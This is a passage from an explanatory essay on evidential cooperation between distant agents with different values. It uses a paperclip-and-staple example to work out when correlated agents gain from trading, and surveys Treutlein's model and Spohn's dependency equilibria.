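Doubling both cross-group influences has the same effect as halving both within-group influences, because only their ratio matters. It has a bigger effect than doubling G, because the condition multiplies the cross-group influences from the two sides, so their product rises fourfold. If nothing else changes, the deal fails when the cross-group influences fall below about 0.082 or the within-group influences rise above about 0.245. An agent would need a very good estimate of its influence to be sure which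 side of these limits it was on.

### When one side is much better at helping

The clippers' leverage is 6, since they make 6 staples for each paperclip they give up, while the staplers' leverage is 1. Suppose instead that the ability to help is evenly divided. A staple costs the clippers $2.45, a paperclip costs the staplers $2.45, and each side's own product still costs it $6. Both sides then have a leverage of about 2.45, which is the square root of 6, so G is still 6.

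A deal is possible in both cases, but on different terms. With equal leverage, each side can give up one unit of its own product. If each group has a million agents, Alice then expects a net gain of about 45,000 paperclips, and Bob expects the same number of staples. In the original case, Alice would expect to lose 100,000 paperclips on those terms. The staplers there have to give up more than the clippers, because each staple they give up produces only one paperclip. If they give up 2.45 staples for every paperclip that a clipper gives up, both sides expect to get back about 22% more than they lose, exactly as they do with equal leverage.

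The condition must give the same result in both cases, because the difference between them depends on the units. If we count staples in packets of 2.45, the clippers in the unequal case provide about 2.45 packets for each paperclip they give up, and the staplers provide 2.45 paperclips for each packet they give up. These are the same numbers as in the equal case.

Agents with limited resources can still make a deal on unequal terms. If every agent has $600 and *k* is 2.4, a stapler can spend its full $600 on 100 paperclips. A clipper then only has to make staples in place of about 42 paperclips, so it spends $250 on 250 staples and the remaining $350 on paperclips.

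### What the calculation assumes

The derivation assumes that all agents in a group are in the same situation, with the same costs, opportunities and beliefs about influence. Finnveden notes that it may be enough for other agents to have a substantial probability of being in that situation, and that uncertainty about this could be one reason the influences are below 1. Everything must also be common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. Otherwise, a clipper might correctly calculate that good terms exist but have no reason to expect the staplers to arrive at the same ones.

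Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation could survive a fair amount of variation and uncertainty, but expects them to make fair deals harder to find. Suppose half the clippers pay $1 for a staple and the other half pay $6. If every clipper has to give up one paperclip, the average clipper provides only 3.5 staples. Alice still needs *k* to be above 2, but Bob now needs it to be below 1.75, so no value of *k* works. If only the clippers with cheap staples have to give up a paperclip, any *k* between 1 and 1.5 works. To find this deal, agents must know how costs vary within the other group. Clippers with different costs must also count as making the same choice when they follow the same rule, even though half of them give up nothing.

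The calculation also assumes that each agent can only join one particular deal or ignore it and pursue its own values. In practice, Alice could look for terms she likes better. At *k* = 2.9, she would expect to gain 90,000 paperclips instead of 40,000, while Bob's expected gain would shrink to 20,000 staples. But staplers who reason the same way would prefer a *k* close to 2, so she can't count on getting 2.9.

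## How does the result depend on the number of agents?

With a million clippers and a million staplers, the condition for a deal didn't depend on the sizes of the groups. But when the groups are small, there may be no terms that suit both sides. When they are large, the ratio of their sizes determines which terms are acceptable, but not whether acceptable terms exist. The gains also keep growing with the population.

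### Small groups

The large-group condition ignores the paperclip that Alice gives up herself. In a small group she has to count it in full, because she is certain to lose it. Her expected loss from joining is then l_A multiplied by

1 + (n_A − 1) × c_AA

instead of n_A × c_AA. The same change applies to Bob, and the condition for a deal becomes

(n_B × c_AB × n_A × c_BA × G) / ([1 + (n_A − 1) × c_AA] × [1 + (n_B − 1) × c_BB]) > 1.

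With one agent on each side, this is the condition for two lone agents. With very many, it is the large-group condition.

In a footnote on small groups, Finnveden counts Alice among the clippers she influences and gives her an influence of 1 on herself. Finnveden calls 1 + 0.2 × (n_A − 1) her average influence on all clippers, but this is her total influence. Dividing it by n_A gives the average.

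Finnveden doesn't work out how many agents a deal needs, but the influences of 0.1 and 0.2 and the G of 6 are enough to do so. For groups of equal size, they give:

| Agents on each side | Product | Alice needs *k* above | Bob needs *k* below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 2.80 | 2.14 |
| 17 | 0.98 | 2.47 | 2.43 |
| 18 | 1.004 | 2.444 | 2.455 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 2.88 |
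| 1,000 | 1.49 | 2.01 | 2.99 |
| Very many | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

A deal first becomes possible with 18 agents on each side, though there is hardly any choice of terms at that size. Alice's average influence on clippers, including herself, is then 4.4 / 18 = 0.244, just under the limit of about 0.245 above which no deal exists. Having 100 agents on each side gives most of the benefit of larger groups. In general, a deal between groups of *n* agents each requires G to exceed (2 + 8/*n*)², which falls from 100 for lone agents towards 4 as *n* grows.

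If the groups differ in size, the condition simplifies to

(n_A − 8) × (n_B − 8) > 96.

Nine clippers need at least 105 staplers to make a deal, ten need 57, and twelve need 33. Eight or fewer can't make a deal with any number of staplers. The two influences are the same in both directions, so the same figures apply to a small group of staplers facing many clippers.

A single clipper can't profit from cooperation even with unlimited staplers, because any deal she would accept leaves each stapler expecting a loss. With a million staplers, Alice would accept if each gave up slightly more than a hundred-thousandth of a staple (say, by making a paperclip with a very small probability), which comes to just over 10 paperclips if they all join. She can't accept less, because she is certain to lose her own paperclip if she joins. Bob has a 0.2 influence on each of the other staplers, so he expects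 them to give up about 2 more staples in total if he joins. In return, he expects only 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 of a staple from the one clipper. With more staplers, each would have to give up less, but Bob's expected loss would stay the same.

### How many agents count as many?

The number of agents needed for a deal depends on how strong the influences are. What an agent gives up itself is negligible compared to what it expects its copies to give up only when the number of copies is much larger than 1/c_AA. If all the influences in the example were a hundred times weaker, a deal would first appear at 2,221 agents on each side instead of 18.

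Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, model weaker influences and a different kind of deal. There are a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values. Each can produce $1 worth of what it values, or $3 worth spread evenly over the values of all the agents. Your choice makes each agent with your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.1 points more likely. If you produce only what you value, your values can expect to get about $21, with $1 from you and $20 from copies. If you cooperate, they can expect about $30, with 3 cents from you, about 60 cents from copies and $29.70 from everybody else.

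If the population shrinks to 100,000 agents, with 1% still on your side, cooperating is still slightly better, at $3.06 against $3.00. Below about 94,000 agents it is worse, because your own dollar is then too large a part of what you give up. Chi and Aldred point out that in their model, agents whose values are very rare would do better to defect. With their numbers and the full population of a million, this applies to any group with fewer than about 1,000 members.

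Oesterheld says this kind of cooperation matters less on Earth partly because Earth has few agents. With fewer agents, an agent's causal effects matter more relative to what its choice indicates about others. In the paperclip example, Alice's own paperclip makes up 23% of her expected loss with 18 agents a side and 0.5% with 1,000.

### Larger groups of unequal size

Once both groups are large, whether a deal is possible no longer depends on n_A or n_B, but the limits on *k* still depend on their ratio. Alice needs *k* to be more than 2 × n_A/n_B, and Bob needs it to be less than 3 × n_A/n_B. If there are ten staplers for every clipper, each stapler has to give up between 0.2 and 0.3 staples for each paperclip a clipper gives up. If there are ten clippers for every stapler, each stapler has to give up between 20 and 30 staples.

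These terms are always the same between the groups, even though they look very unequal between individuals. For each paperclip the clippers give up as a group, the staplers as a group give up between 2 and 3 staples. Changing the number of agents only affects how many of them share each side's part of the exchange.

So the cancellation depends on the agents being able to adjust the terms. Suppose instead that every agent must give up either exactly one unit of its own product or nothing. Then *k* is 1, and both sides gain only if there are between 2 and 3 times as many staplers as clippers. Alice would expect to lose if the numbers were equal, and Bob would expect to lose if there were four times as many staplers as clippers. Agents might be stuck with such terms if "one each" were the only rule obvious enough for all of them to arrive at independently.

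Limited resources can also constrain adjustable terms. Suppose again that every agent has $600 and that the staplers give up 2.4 staples for each paperclip the clippers give up. If a million agents on each side all join, there are about 58 million more paperclips and 150 million more staples.

With ten million clippers and still only a million staplers, the totals are the same. Each clipper spends $25 on staples instead of $250, because the staplers are already spending all their money on paperclips and can't offer more in return. If there are more staplers instead, the gains rise until there are 2.4 million of them, when the clippers are also spending all their money.

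### How the gains grow

When both groups grow together, the gains grow in proportion. At *k* = 2.4, with each clipper giving up one paperclip, universal cooperation between groups of 1,000 would produce 1,400 more paperclips and 3,600 more staples. With groups of a million, both figures are a thousand times larger. Alice expects to gain 0.04*n* − 0.8 paperclips from her own decision to join, where *n* is the number of agents on each side. That is about 39 paperclips for groups of 1,000 and about 40,000 for groups of a million.

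The size of the gain doesn't matter to an agent who is sure of its decision theory and has nothing else to consider, but it can matter a great deal to one who is unsure. On CDT, Alice loses one paperclip by joining, however many agents there are, while on EDT her expected gain rises with the population. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is uncertain between the two theories should act on EDT if there are enough correlated agents, even if CDT seems considerably more likely to be right.

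### When the two sides disagree about the numbers

The ratio n_A/n_B cancels only if both sides use the same value for it. Finnveden notes that disagreement about it could prevent a deal or, more rarely, make one possible.

Suppose the two groups are equal in size, but each side thinks its own is larger by a factor *d*. Alice then needs *k* to be above 2*d*, since she expects to lose more paperclips relative to what the staplers provide. Bob needs *k* to be below 3/*d*. Some *k* satisfies both only if *d*² is less than 1.5, which means *d* is less than about 1.22. If each side thinks it is 20% more numerous than the other, any *k* between 2.4 and 2.5 works, but at 30% no *k* does. In general, the product in the large-group condition has to be greater than *d*² instead of 1.

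The opposite mistake can make a deal possible. If staples cost the clippers $2 each, G is 3 and normally no terms are acceptable to both sides, because Alice needs *k* above 2 and Bob needs it below 1.5. But if each side overestimates the other's numbers by 20%, Alice will accept anything above 1.67 and Bob anything below 1.8. They could then settle on 1.7 and each expect to profit, although both would expect to lose if they knew the correct numbers.

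However, agents can disagree without either making a mistake. Finnveden suggests that this could happen if each agent treats its own existence as evidence that agents like itself are common. Suppose that, at the outset, the universe is equally likely to contain three million clippers and one million staplers or one million clippers and three million staplers.

Alice then takes into account that she is a clipper. She can use the self-indication assumption, which multiplies the probability of each possibility by the number of agents in her situation that it contains, or the self-sampling assumption, under which she reasons as if she were a random member of the population. Both give the same result here because the total population is four million either way. Alice becomes 75% confident that clippers are the majority, and Bob becomes 75% confident that staplers are.

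Alice now expects 2.5 million clippers and 1.5 million staplers, so she needs *k* to be above 3.33. Bob expects the reverse and needs *k* to be below 1.8. Before they took their own existence into account, both would have expected two million of each, and any *k* between 2 and 3 would have worked. With two possibilities that mirror each other like this, a deal is still possible after the update only if the larger group is less than about 1.93 times the size of the smaller one.

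Alice and Bob can't settle the matter by learning about each other. If Alice learns that some staplers exist and have reached the opposite conclusion, she has no reason to change her mind, since such staplers would exist in either case. Bostrom's *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning* discusses a case where probabilities differ between observers without any paradox.

People disagree about whether an agent that follows EDT should update in this way. One objection is that updating would count the same agents twice. Alice first raises the probability that there are many clippers because she is one of them, and then multiplies by the number of clippers when she calculates what her decision is evidence for. An updateless agent avoids this by using its original probabilities, so it could still make the deal. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, however, defends combining EDT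 with these assumptions. If agents should update in this way, uncertainty about which values are common is a serious obstacle to trade, since real agents could easily be wrong about the ratio by much more than a factor of two.

Some updates are harmless. For example, if Alice and Bob both conclude from their existence that the universe contains many agents of every kind, they will expect larger gains and still agree about the ratio.

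Oesterheld considers the related objection that we should act only on our own values because we will never know how common any others are. The reply is that we don't know how common our own values are either. Someone from a planet where everyone had the same values might reasonably give little weight to any particular alternative. But people on Earth value many different things, and nobody has a reason at the outset to assume that their own values are the most widespread. This is a fair answer to the objection as stated, but after updating, everyone might still think their own values are somewhat more common than other people think they are.

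Treutlein assumes that everyone knows how many universes there are and starts with the same probabilities about who lives in them. Treutlein is unsure how much of the argument would hold if their starting probabilities differed.

### Ten million more cooperators

Arguments for cooperation often rely on the large number of agents. In Oesterheld's illustration, a 1% influence on a billion agents means ten million more cooperators. Whether this is a reason to cooperate depends on what we give up to gain those ten million.

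Suppose there are also a billion agents who share our values, and that the other side's position mirrors ours. If our influence on each of our copies is also 1%, our cooperating means that ten million more of them give something up. Any G above 1 is then enough for a deal. If our influence is 2%, which gives the ratio Finnveden assumes, G has to be above 4. If it is 10%, a hundred million more copies give something up, and G has to be above 100. The number of cooperators on the other side is ten million in all three cases.

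If our influence is weak on all agents, large numbers of agents can make up for it. But adding more agents to both sides doesn't help if our influence is much weaker on agents with other values than on agents with our own.

Oesterheld treats the many agents who are not correlated with us as harmless. We benefit their values without getting anything back, but that doesn't reduce what we get from the rest. Treutlein reaches the same conclusion for large populations, provided that the same share of each group is correlated. If only one in 10,000 clippers and one in 10,000 staplers are correlated with the others, both groups shrink by the same factor and the terms of the deal stay the same. If clippers are ten times as likely as staplers to take part, *k* has to be ten times as high. If each side thinks that taking part is more common among its own kind, this has the same effect as disagreeing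 about how many clippers and staplers exist. The two sides may then find no deal even if they agree on those numbers.

### How certain is the gain?

Oesterheld's reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging depends on the agents being nearly independent, but they can't be entirely independent. Suppose each of the billion agents has a 50% chance of cooperating and has the same 1% influence on every other agent as we have on them. Their choices are then correlated, and the standard deviation of the proportion who cooperate is √(0.01 × 0.25) = 0.05, or 50 million agents. If their choices were independent, it would be only about 16,000 agents.

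Our decision shifts the expected number of cooperators by ten million, which is a fifth of that standard deviation. A larger population would not make the shift clearer, because the uncertainty grows in proportion. So if we cooperate, we should expect a slightly higher total, but we are still far from certain that it will be higher than we would otherwise have expected.

This weakens the claim that the benefit is very likely, but it doesn't turn the argument into a Pascal's mugging. A 1% influence might reflect a slight change in our estimate of how common cooperation is, or a 1% chance that all of these agents decide exactly as we do. Neither depends on the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's mugging troubling. The argument would be much closer to a Pascal's mugging if the influence were one in a trillion and came entirely from a single uncertainty shared by all the agents.

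### Infinite populations

These calculations use finite numbers of agents. If there are infinitely many clippers and infinitely many staplers, Alice's expected gain and expected loss are both infinite, so their difference is undefined. In ordinary arithmetic with infinities, the total gain is also the same whether infinitely many agents gain $1 each or $2 each.

Our derivation of the large-group condition doesn't carry over to infinite groups. The condition contains only influences and costs, but we derived it by cancelling n_A and n_B, and the limits on *k* still depend on their ratio. With infinite groups, counting doesn't determine a ratio. We could list the agents as clipper, stapler, clipper, stapler and so on, or as two clippers followed by one stapler over and over. Both lists eventually include everybody, but clippers appear as often as staplers in the first and twice as often in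 the second.

An obvious remedy is to use densities. In an infinite space with agents spread evenly through it, we can count the clippers and staplers within a sphere and find the limit of their ratio as the sphere grows. If there are twice as many clippers as staplers per unit of volume, *k* has to be between 4 and 6. The gains also become averages. At *k* = 2.4 with equal densities, Alice expects 0.04 more paperclips per clipper.

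One paperclip more or less makes no difference to the density of paperclips in an infinite universe, so an agent who cares only about the density has no reason to do anything for its causal effects. Alice's decision can matter to the density only as evidence about infinitely many other decisions. Oesterheld similarly observes that an agent can affect an infinite amount of value in this way even though each of its copies has only a finite effect. He is unsure whether this makes the ethics of infinite worlds harder or is a step towards solving it, but he expects a solution to preserve most conclusions from the finite case.

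Densities help less when the agents do not share a single space. For example, if eternal inflation is correct, there are many universes, and cosmologists have not agreed on how to compare how often different things happen across them. Two agents who used different methods could get very different ratios of clippers to staplers. They would be in the same position as agents who disagree about finite numbers, and in the paperclip example a discrepancy of 1.5 between their ratios would be enough to rule out a deal.

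### As many value systems as agents

So far, we have assumed that many agents hold each value system. Treutlein points out that this may be wrong. If there are as many value systems as agents, adding agents doesn't increase the number who hold any particular values, and the situation may resemble one with only a few agents.

We can check this by extending the paperclip example. Suppose every value system has *s* agents, and each cooperator gives up 1 unit for its own values to produce *h* units for one other value system, chosen at random. An agent's own side then gets help from *s* cooperators on average if everyone takes part, no matter how many value systems there are. With the same influences as before, cooperating pays if

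0.1 × *s* × *h* > 1 + 0.2 × (*s* − 1).

If *h* is 2.45, so that each side's leverage is the square root of 6, *s* has to be at least 18. This is the same threshold as for two groups, and a million groups would not lower it. If every agent has unique values, *s* is 1, and *h* has to be more than 10.

Oesterheld's calculation about agents with unrelated values seems more favourable. There, helping *m* others is better if their total benefit, *m* × b_other, is greater than the b_u that an agent could produce for itself. An agent should then give its own values no priority at all and simply do the most good it can for the whole group. But the calculation assumes that all the agents decide alike. If each has only an influence of *c* on the others, the requirement becomes

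*c* × *m* × b_other > b_u

when there are many agents. At *c* = 0.01, the help has to be worth more than 100 times what the agent gives up. The total number of agents still makes no difference, but the number who benefit from each act does. That is why extra players made cooperation easier in the letter game, where every C helped all the other players.

Agents with unique values therefore need acts that many others value at once. Suppose one agent can build a society full of art, science and happy lives, and others value this as much as the builder values the project it gave up. With an influence of 0.01, the society must appeal to more than 100 other agents. This is easier when the agents' values are unique but similar, because what benefits one usually benefits the rest. But similar values also make the agents more like copies, and an agent who counts its neighbours' sacrifices as partly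 its own loses more when they cooperate.

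## What does a full game-theoretic model show?

The earlier calculations took each agent's influence as given and compared joining one deal with ignoring it. Treutlein built a more general model, in which agents don't know who else exists and can choose among many actions. It gives nearly the same condition for a deal, and also shows what agents would have to believe about one another for cooperation to be rational and how much they could gain.

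### Universes as players

The model has *n* players. Each is a universe, or a region too far from the others for any contact, with one civilisation in it. Each player has a type, which determines what its civilisation values and how much it can do for each type's values, including its own. Clippers and staplers are two types. Clippers who pay $1 for a staple and clippers who pay $6 would count as different types, because their options differ.

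Each player knows its own type but not the others' types. All players start with the same prior over possible assignments of types to universes, and each updates on its own type. Let p(t' | t) be the probability that a player of type *t* then gives to another player being of type *t'*. The universes are interchangeable, so this probability is the same for every other player.

Values are additive. If h(t', t) is what a player of type *t'* provides to the values of type *t*, then the expected utility of a player of type *t* is

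h(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ_t' p(t' | t) × h(t', t).

The first term is what the player does for its own values in its own universe. The second is what it expects the other *n* − 1 players, some of whom may share its type, to do for those values.

With three players and two equally likely types, a clipper knows its own type and thinks each of the other two players has a 50% chance of being a clipper. It therefore expects two clippers and one stapler on average. With a million players, it expects almost exactly half a million of each. Its own contribution is then a negligible part of the total, as Alice's own paperclip was in a large group, so we can drop the first term.

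### The condition for gains

Suppose again that each clipper gives up one paperclip to make 6 staples, and each stapler gives up *k* staples to make *k* paperclips. If a clipper thinks that any other player is a clipper with probability *p*, then everyone's joining instead of nobody's joining changes its expected number of paperclips by

(n − 1) × [(1 − p) × k − p] − 1.

When *n* is large, this is positive if *k* is more than p/(1 − p). If staplers also give probability *p* to their own type, they gain when *k* is less than 6(1 − p)/p. At *p* = 2/3, *k* has to be between 2 and 3. The limits are the same for a million agents on each side with influences of 0.2 within groups and 0.1 across them. In both cases, a clipper gives twice as much weight to what other clippers do as to what staplers do.

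For any two types A and B, both sides gain if

p(B | A) × k × g_A > p(A | A) × l_A and p(A | B) × g_B > p(B | B) × k × l_B.

Multiplying the ratios as before, we find that some *k* satisfies both exactly when

[p(B | A) × p(A | B)] / [p(A | A) × p(B | B)] × G > 1.

This is the large-group condition with beliefs about types in place of numbers multiplied by influences. In Alice's requirement, p(B | A) replaces n_B × c_AB, and p(A | A) replaces n_A × c_AA. If both types give probability *p* to their own type, *G* must be greater than (p/(1 − p))², which is 1 at *p* = 1/2, 4 at 2/3 and 9 at 3/4. The clippers and staplers, with a *G* of 6, can't make a deal if *p* is above about 0.71.

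As before, a type's rarity doesn't prevent cooperation if both sides agree on how common each type is. If everyone thinks three quarters of all players are clippers, the fraction is 1, so any *G* above 1 is enough.

The comparison between everyone joining and nobody joining assumes that all players decide alike. To allow for weaker connections between their decisions, Treutlein divides each type into cooperators, who all reason in the same way, and the rest, whose choices are independent of the cooperators' choices. A cooperator then weights each type by the probability that another player is a cooperator of that type. Suppose Alice thinks that clippers and staplers are equally common, but that 20% of clippers and 10% of staplers reason as she does. The weights are 0.1 and 0.05, so she again gives clippers twice the weight of staplers.

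Only the relative weights matter when *n* is large, so Treutlein leaves this division out of the main model and uses p(t' | t) to represent both how common type t' is and how likely its members are to reason like a player of type t. A *p* of 2/3 can mean that two thirds of players share Alice's values, or that half do but are twice as likely as the rest to reason like her, or something in between. This simplifies the mathematics, but *p* then includes the quantity that is hardest to estimate.

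### Why Nash equilibria rule out cooperation

In a Nash equilibrium, each player treats the others' actions as independent of its own. A player's own action then affects only the first term of its expected utility, so it picks the action that maximizes h(t, t). This means it serves its own values in its own universe and ignores everyone else. Treutlein proves that this is the only Nash equilibrium, apart from ties between equally good actions. The result holds for any number of players and however large *G* is.

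One of Treutlein's examples has two equally likely types of player. A player can produce 3 units for its own type's values and nothing for the other's, or 2 units for each. Helping therefore gives up 1 unit for the player's own type and provides 2 for the other, so *G* is 4. With 11 players, each expects 3 + 10 × 1.5 = 18 units if all of them serve only their own values, and 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 if all of them help. In the only Nash equilibrium, all of them serve only their own values.

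### Dependency equilibria

Treutlein describes cooperation as a dependency equilibrium, a concept the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defined in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007). Such an equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over all the players' actions. Each action with positive probability must have at least as high an expected utility, conditional on the player taking it, as any other action available to that player. The probabilities describe what the players believe, so nobody has to randomise.

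Spohn applies this to a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. One dependency equilibrium is the following set of beliefs:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Ann defects** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 3/4, so she expects 3/4 × 2 = 1.5. If she defects, Bob cooperates with probability 1/4, so she expects 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5. Both actions are equally good for her, and the same is true for Bob.

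This is one of a family of equilibria in which each player's probability of cooperating, *x*, ranges from 0 to 1. Both players cooperate with probability *x*(1 + *x*)/2, both defect with probability (1 − *x*)(2 − *x*)/2, and each of the two outcomes where only one cooperates has probability *x*(1 − *x*)/2. When *x* is strictly between 0 and 1, Ann's influence on Bob is 0.5, because that is the influence at which she is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 1, and Bob's cooperation raises it by 2. When *x* is 0 or 1, one of her actions has probability 0, so her influence is undefined.

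At *x* = 1, both players are certain to cooperate. Ann never defects, so calculating the probability that Bob cooperates if she defects would mean dividing by zero. The definition avoids this by approaching certainty in steps. Suppose both cooperate with probability 0.99 and both defect with probability 0.01, then 0.999 and 0.001, and so on. At every step, Ann expects 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. The same is true in the limit, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

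The correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, already allowed for dependence between players. An imaginary mediator picks a combination of actions at random and tells each player only their own part. The arrangement is stable if no player would do better by disobeying while the others obey. This doesn't support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player told to cooperate always does better by defecting if the other player's action stays fixed. In a dependency equilibrium, Ann instead asks what Bob would probably be doing if she defected.

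In Treutlein's example with 11 players, suppose that players of the same type always act alike. Let *P* be the probability that the other type helps if yours does, and *Q* the probability that it helps if yours doesn't. You expect 12 + 10*P* units if you help and 18 + 10*Q* if you don't, so helping is better if *P* − *Q* is more than 0.6. With more players, this threshold falls towards 0.5, the value the large-group condition gives when *G* is 4 and within-group influence is 1. With only two players, you expect 3 + *P* if you help and 4.5 + *Q* if you don't, so no beliefs about the other type would make helping worthwhile.

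### Which outcomes can be equilibria?

Treutlein extends a theorem of Spohn's from two-player games to games with any number of players, who can have different types. Any plan that assigns an action to each type is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for every type as some Nash equilibrium.

The proof constructs beliefs that support the plan. Suppose all players are almost certain that everyone will follow it, but leave a small probability that it fails and everyone plays the Nash equilibrium instead. A player who follows the plan is almost certain that the others are following it too, and so expects the payoff it provides. A player who does something else must conclude that the plan has failed, because otherwise they would be following it. The others must then be playing the Nash equilibrium, and no reply to that gives the player more than their Nash equilibrium payoff. The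 plan gives them at least that much, so following it is the best choice. This remains true as the probability of failure shrinks to zero.

Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove a stronger version in a later paper, also titled *Dependency Equilibria*. Any combination of actions that is at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium, even if the first one isn't a Nash equilibrium.

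These theorems show that beliefs supporting cooperation exist, but not that anyone should hold them. In the earlier example where Alice and Bob are each alone, she could give up one paperclip to make 6 staples, and he could give up 3 staples to make 3 paperclips. Both would be better off than if each served only their own values, so the plan is a dependency equilibrium. But each had an influence of only 0.1 on the other, so no deal was possible. The proof instead assumes beliefs in which each has an influence of 1 on the other. In a large population, it likewise assumes that a single defection is evidence that everybody has abandoned the plan.

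Treutlein also proves that if each player's action gives that player no evidence about the others' actions, every dependency equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Dependency equilibria can therefore differ from Nash equilibria only when the agents' actions are correlated.

### Too many equilibria

Agents can't work out what to do from these theorems alone, even if they expect to be strongly correlated. In the large-universe example with *p* = 2/3, every *k* between 2 and 3 gives a dependency equilibrium, and so does making no deal. Spohn and colleagues give a similar example about dividing $4. One player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. If the proposer can offer only $1 or $2, both splits can be dependency equilibria. Offering $2 is best for the proposer if offering $1 makes rejection likely enough. With more possible offers, every division can be an equilibrium.

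Some dependency equilibria are bad for everyone. Suppose two players get $2 each if both choose the first of two options, $1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. If each is sure that the other will choose differently whichever option they pick, both options have an expected value of zero. Neither is better, so this is a dependency equilibrium. The only general guarantee, which Spohn and colleagues also prove, is that each player expects at least the most they could secure regardless of what the others did.

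The set of equilibria also grows quickly with the number of players. For two players with two actions each, a joint distribution has three free probabilities. Requiring both actions to be equally good for each player removes two of them, which leaves a curve. With ten players, there are 1,023 free probabilities and the same requirement removes only ten, which leaves 1,013. *Dependency equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) confirms that this count holds for almost all games, though part of the resulting set may lie outside the range of valid probabilities. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) describes software that can work out the equations for a particular game, but players would still need another reason to settle on one solution.

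### Where could the beliefs come from?

Spohn had the idea in the early 1980s but put it aside for years because it seemed to require a causal loop, in which Ann's choice depends on Bob's and Bob's on Ann's. He eventually answered that two actions can be correlated because they have a common cause, even if neither affects the other. Spohn and colleagues illustrate this with the two criminals in the original prisoner's dilemma, who have long committed crimes together and may have come to think alike well before the police put them in separate cells.

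Agents in separate universes have no shared past of this kind. Treutlein suggests that the similarity of their reasoning could take its place. This similarity might be a logical connection that doesn't need a common cause, or we might count the shared way of reasoning as an abstract common cause.

Spohn and colleagues also examine players who revise their beliefs step by step. Under the procedures they study, if the beliefs settle, they settle on a dependency equilibrium. In one procedure, a player records which combinations of actions have occurred in real or imagined rounds of the game and expects future rounds to be similar. Distant agents never see what the others did, so they would have to rely on imagined rounds, and agents who imagined them differently could end up with different beliefs.

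Alice's beliefs are also hard to separate from her choice. The definition takes the conditional probabilities as given when determining the best action. But to work out what her choice is evidence for, Alice has to work out how similar agents would reason, while they try to do the same about her. Treutlein argues that she therefore can't settle her beliefs before choosing, because some of her choices are already part of forming those beliefs. For example, committing to respond to others in a certain way might change what she should expect from them. The model doesn't include this process.

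Treutlein also lists three alternatives to dependency equilibria for representing such reasoning, but does not examine them. Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami (2015) proposed evidential equilibria. Spohn and colleagues consider this concept the closest to their own, although al-Nowaihi and Dhami treat the reasoning as a psychological bias. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass (2018) studied "translucent" players, who believe that others may partly detect their decisions. Brendan Daley and Philipp Sadowski (2017) modelled "magical thinking", in which people behave as if their own choice affected what others do.

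### How quickly do the gains shrink?

So far, helping has had a fixed exchange rate, such as one paperclip for 6 staples. With a fixed rate, the agents should trade as much as their resources allow if *G* is above the threshold, and otherwise they shouldn't trade at all. Treutlein also considers diminishing returns, where the first resources that a universe devotes to some values do more for those values than later ones.

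Each example has two types in symmetrical positions, a large *n*, and players who can split their resources between the two types' values. The players choose the split that gives both types the largest equal gain. In the square-root case, a player has one unit of resources, and spending an amount *x* on a type's values is worth √*x* by those values. In the logarithmic case, spending *x* units is worth log *x*. The table gives each type's gain over what it would expect if everybody served only their own values. For comparison, the second column gives the *G* that a deal needs when prices are fixed.

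| Probability of own type (*p*) | Fixed prices: *G* needed | Square root | Logarithm, 100 units | Logarithm, 10⁹ units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | more than 1 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 3/4 | more than 9 | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.9 | more than 81 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |
| 0.99 | more than 9,801 | 0.005% | none | 0.7% |

With square-root returns, some trade is worthwhile however unlikely the other type is. A player who moves the first 1% of its resources to the other type's values loses about 0.005 by its own values and provides 0.1 by the other's, which is 20 times as much. Its leverage falls as it moves more. The players should stop when each side's leverage falls to p/(1 − p). At *p* = 3/4 this is 3, which they reach when each has moved 10% of its resources. If the two sides have unequal leverage, they should stop when the product of the two, *G*, falls to (p/(1 − p))². This is also the threshold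 for trade with fixed leverage.

The gains still quickly become tiny as the other type becomes less likely. The gain is √(1 + ((1 − p)/p)²) − 1, which is about half the square of (1 − p)/p when the chance of meeting the other type is small. Stuart Armstrong found the same effect in an earlier model of trade between agents who can't interact, and called it a "double decrease". A clipper expects fewer staplers to help it, and each stapler also sends less because it expects fewer clippers to help it in return. At *p* = 0.9, each player gives 1.2% of its resources to the other type.

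Logarithmic returns remove most of the second decrease. The best split gives the other type a share 1 − *p* of the resources, so at *p* = 0.9 each player gives away 10%. If a player has 10⁹ units and spends them all on its own values, they are worth 20.7 to it, using natural logarithms. Giving away a tenth lowers this by only 0.1, while the other type's values receive 18.4. Each helper is therefore worth nearly as much to a type as one of its own members, and the gain falls roughly in proportion to the number of helpers.

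Treutlein connects this with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", a situation in which resources are so plentiful that everyone gains far more from reaching a deal than from getting a larger share. How plentiful they must be depends on the amount at which a value system starts to benefit. In the logarithmic case, one unit is worth nothing and benefits start above that, so 10⁹ units is a billion times the threshold. With only 100 units, the gains are smaller, and trade stops once the other type's probability falls to 1%.

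So two agents can have the same beliefs about each other but very different reasons to cooperate. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and can always make another with the same amount of resources, is in the first situation and may find no deal at all. An agent that needs few resources to satisfy its main wants is closer to the logarithmic case. Real agents may also differ from each other in this respect, but Treutlein's two examples are symmetrical, and the paper leaves the effect of unequal returns for later work.

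### When values are not additive

Like average utilitarians, people have non-additive values if they think that something, such as great art, matters less the more of it the whole universe already contains. This differs from diminishing returns within each universe, which the model allows.

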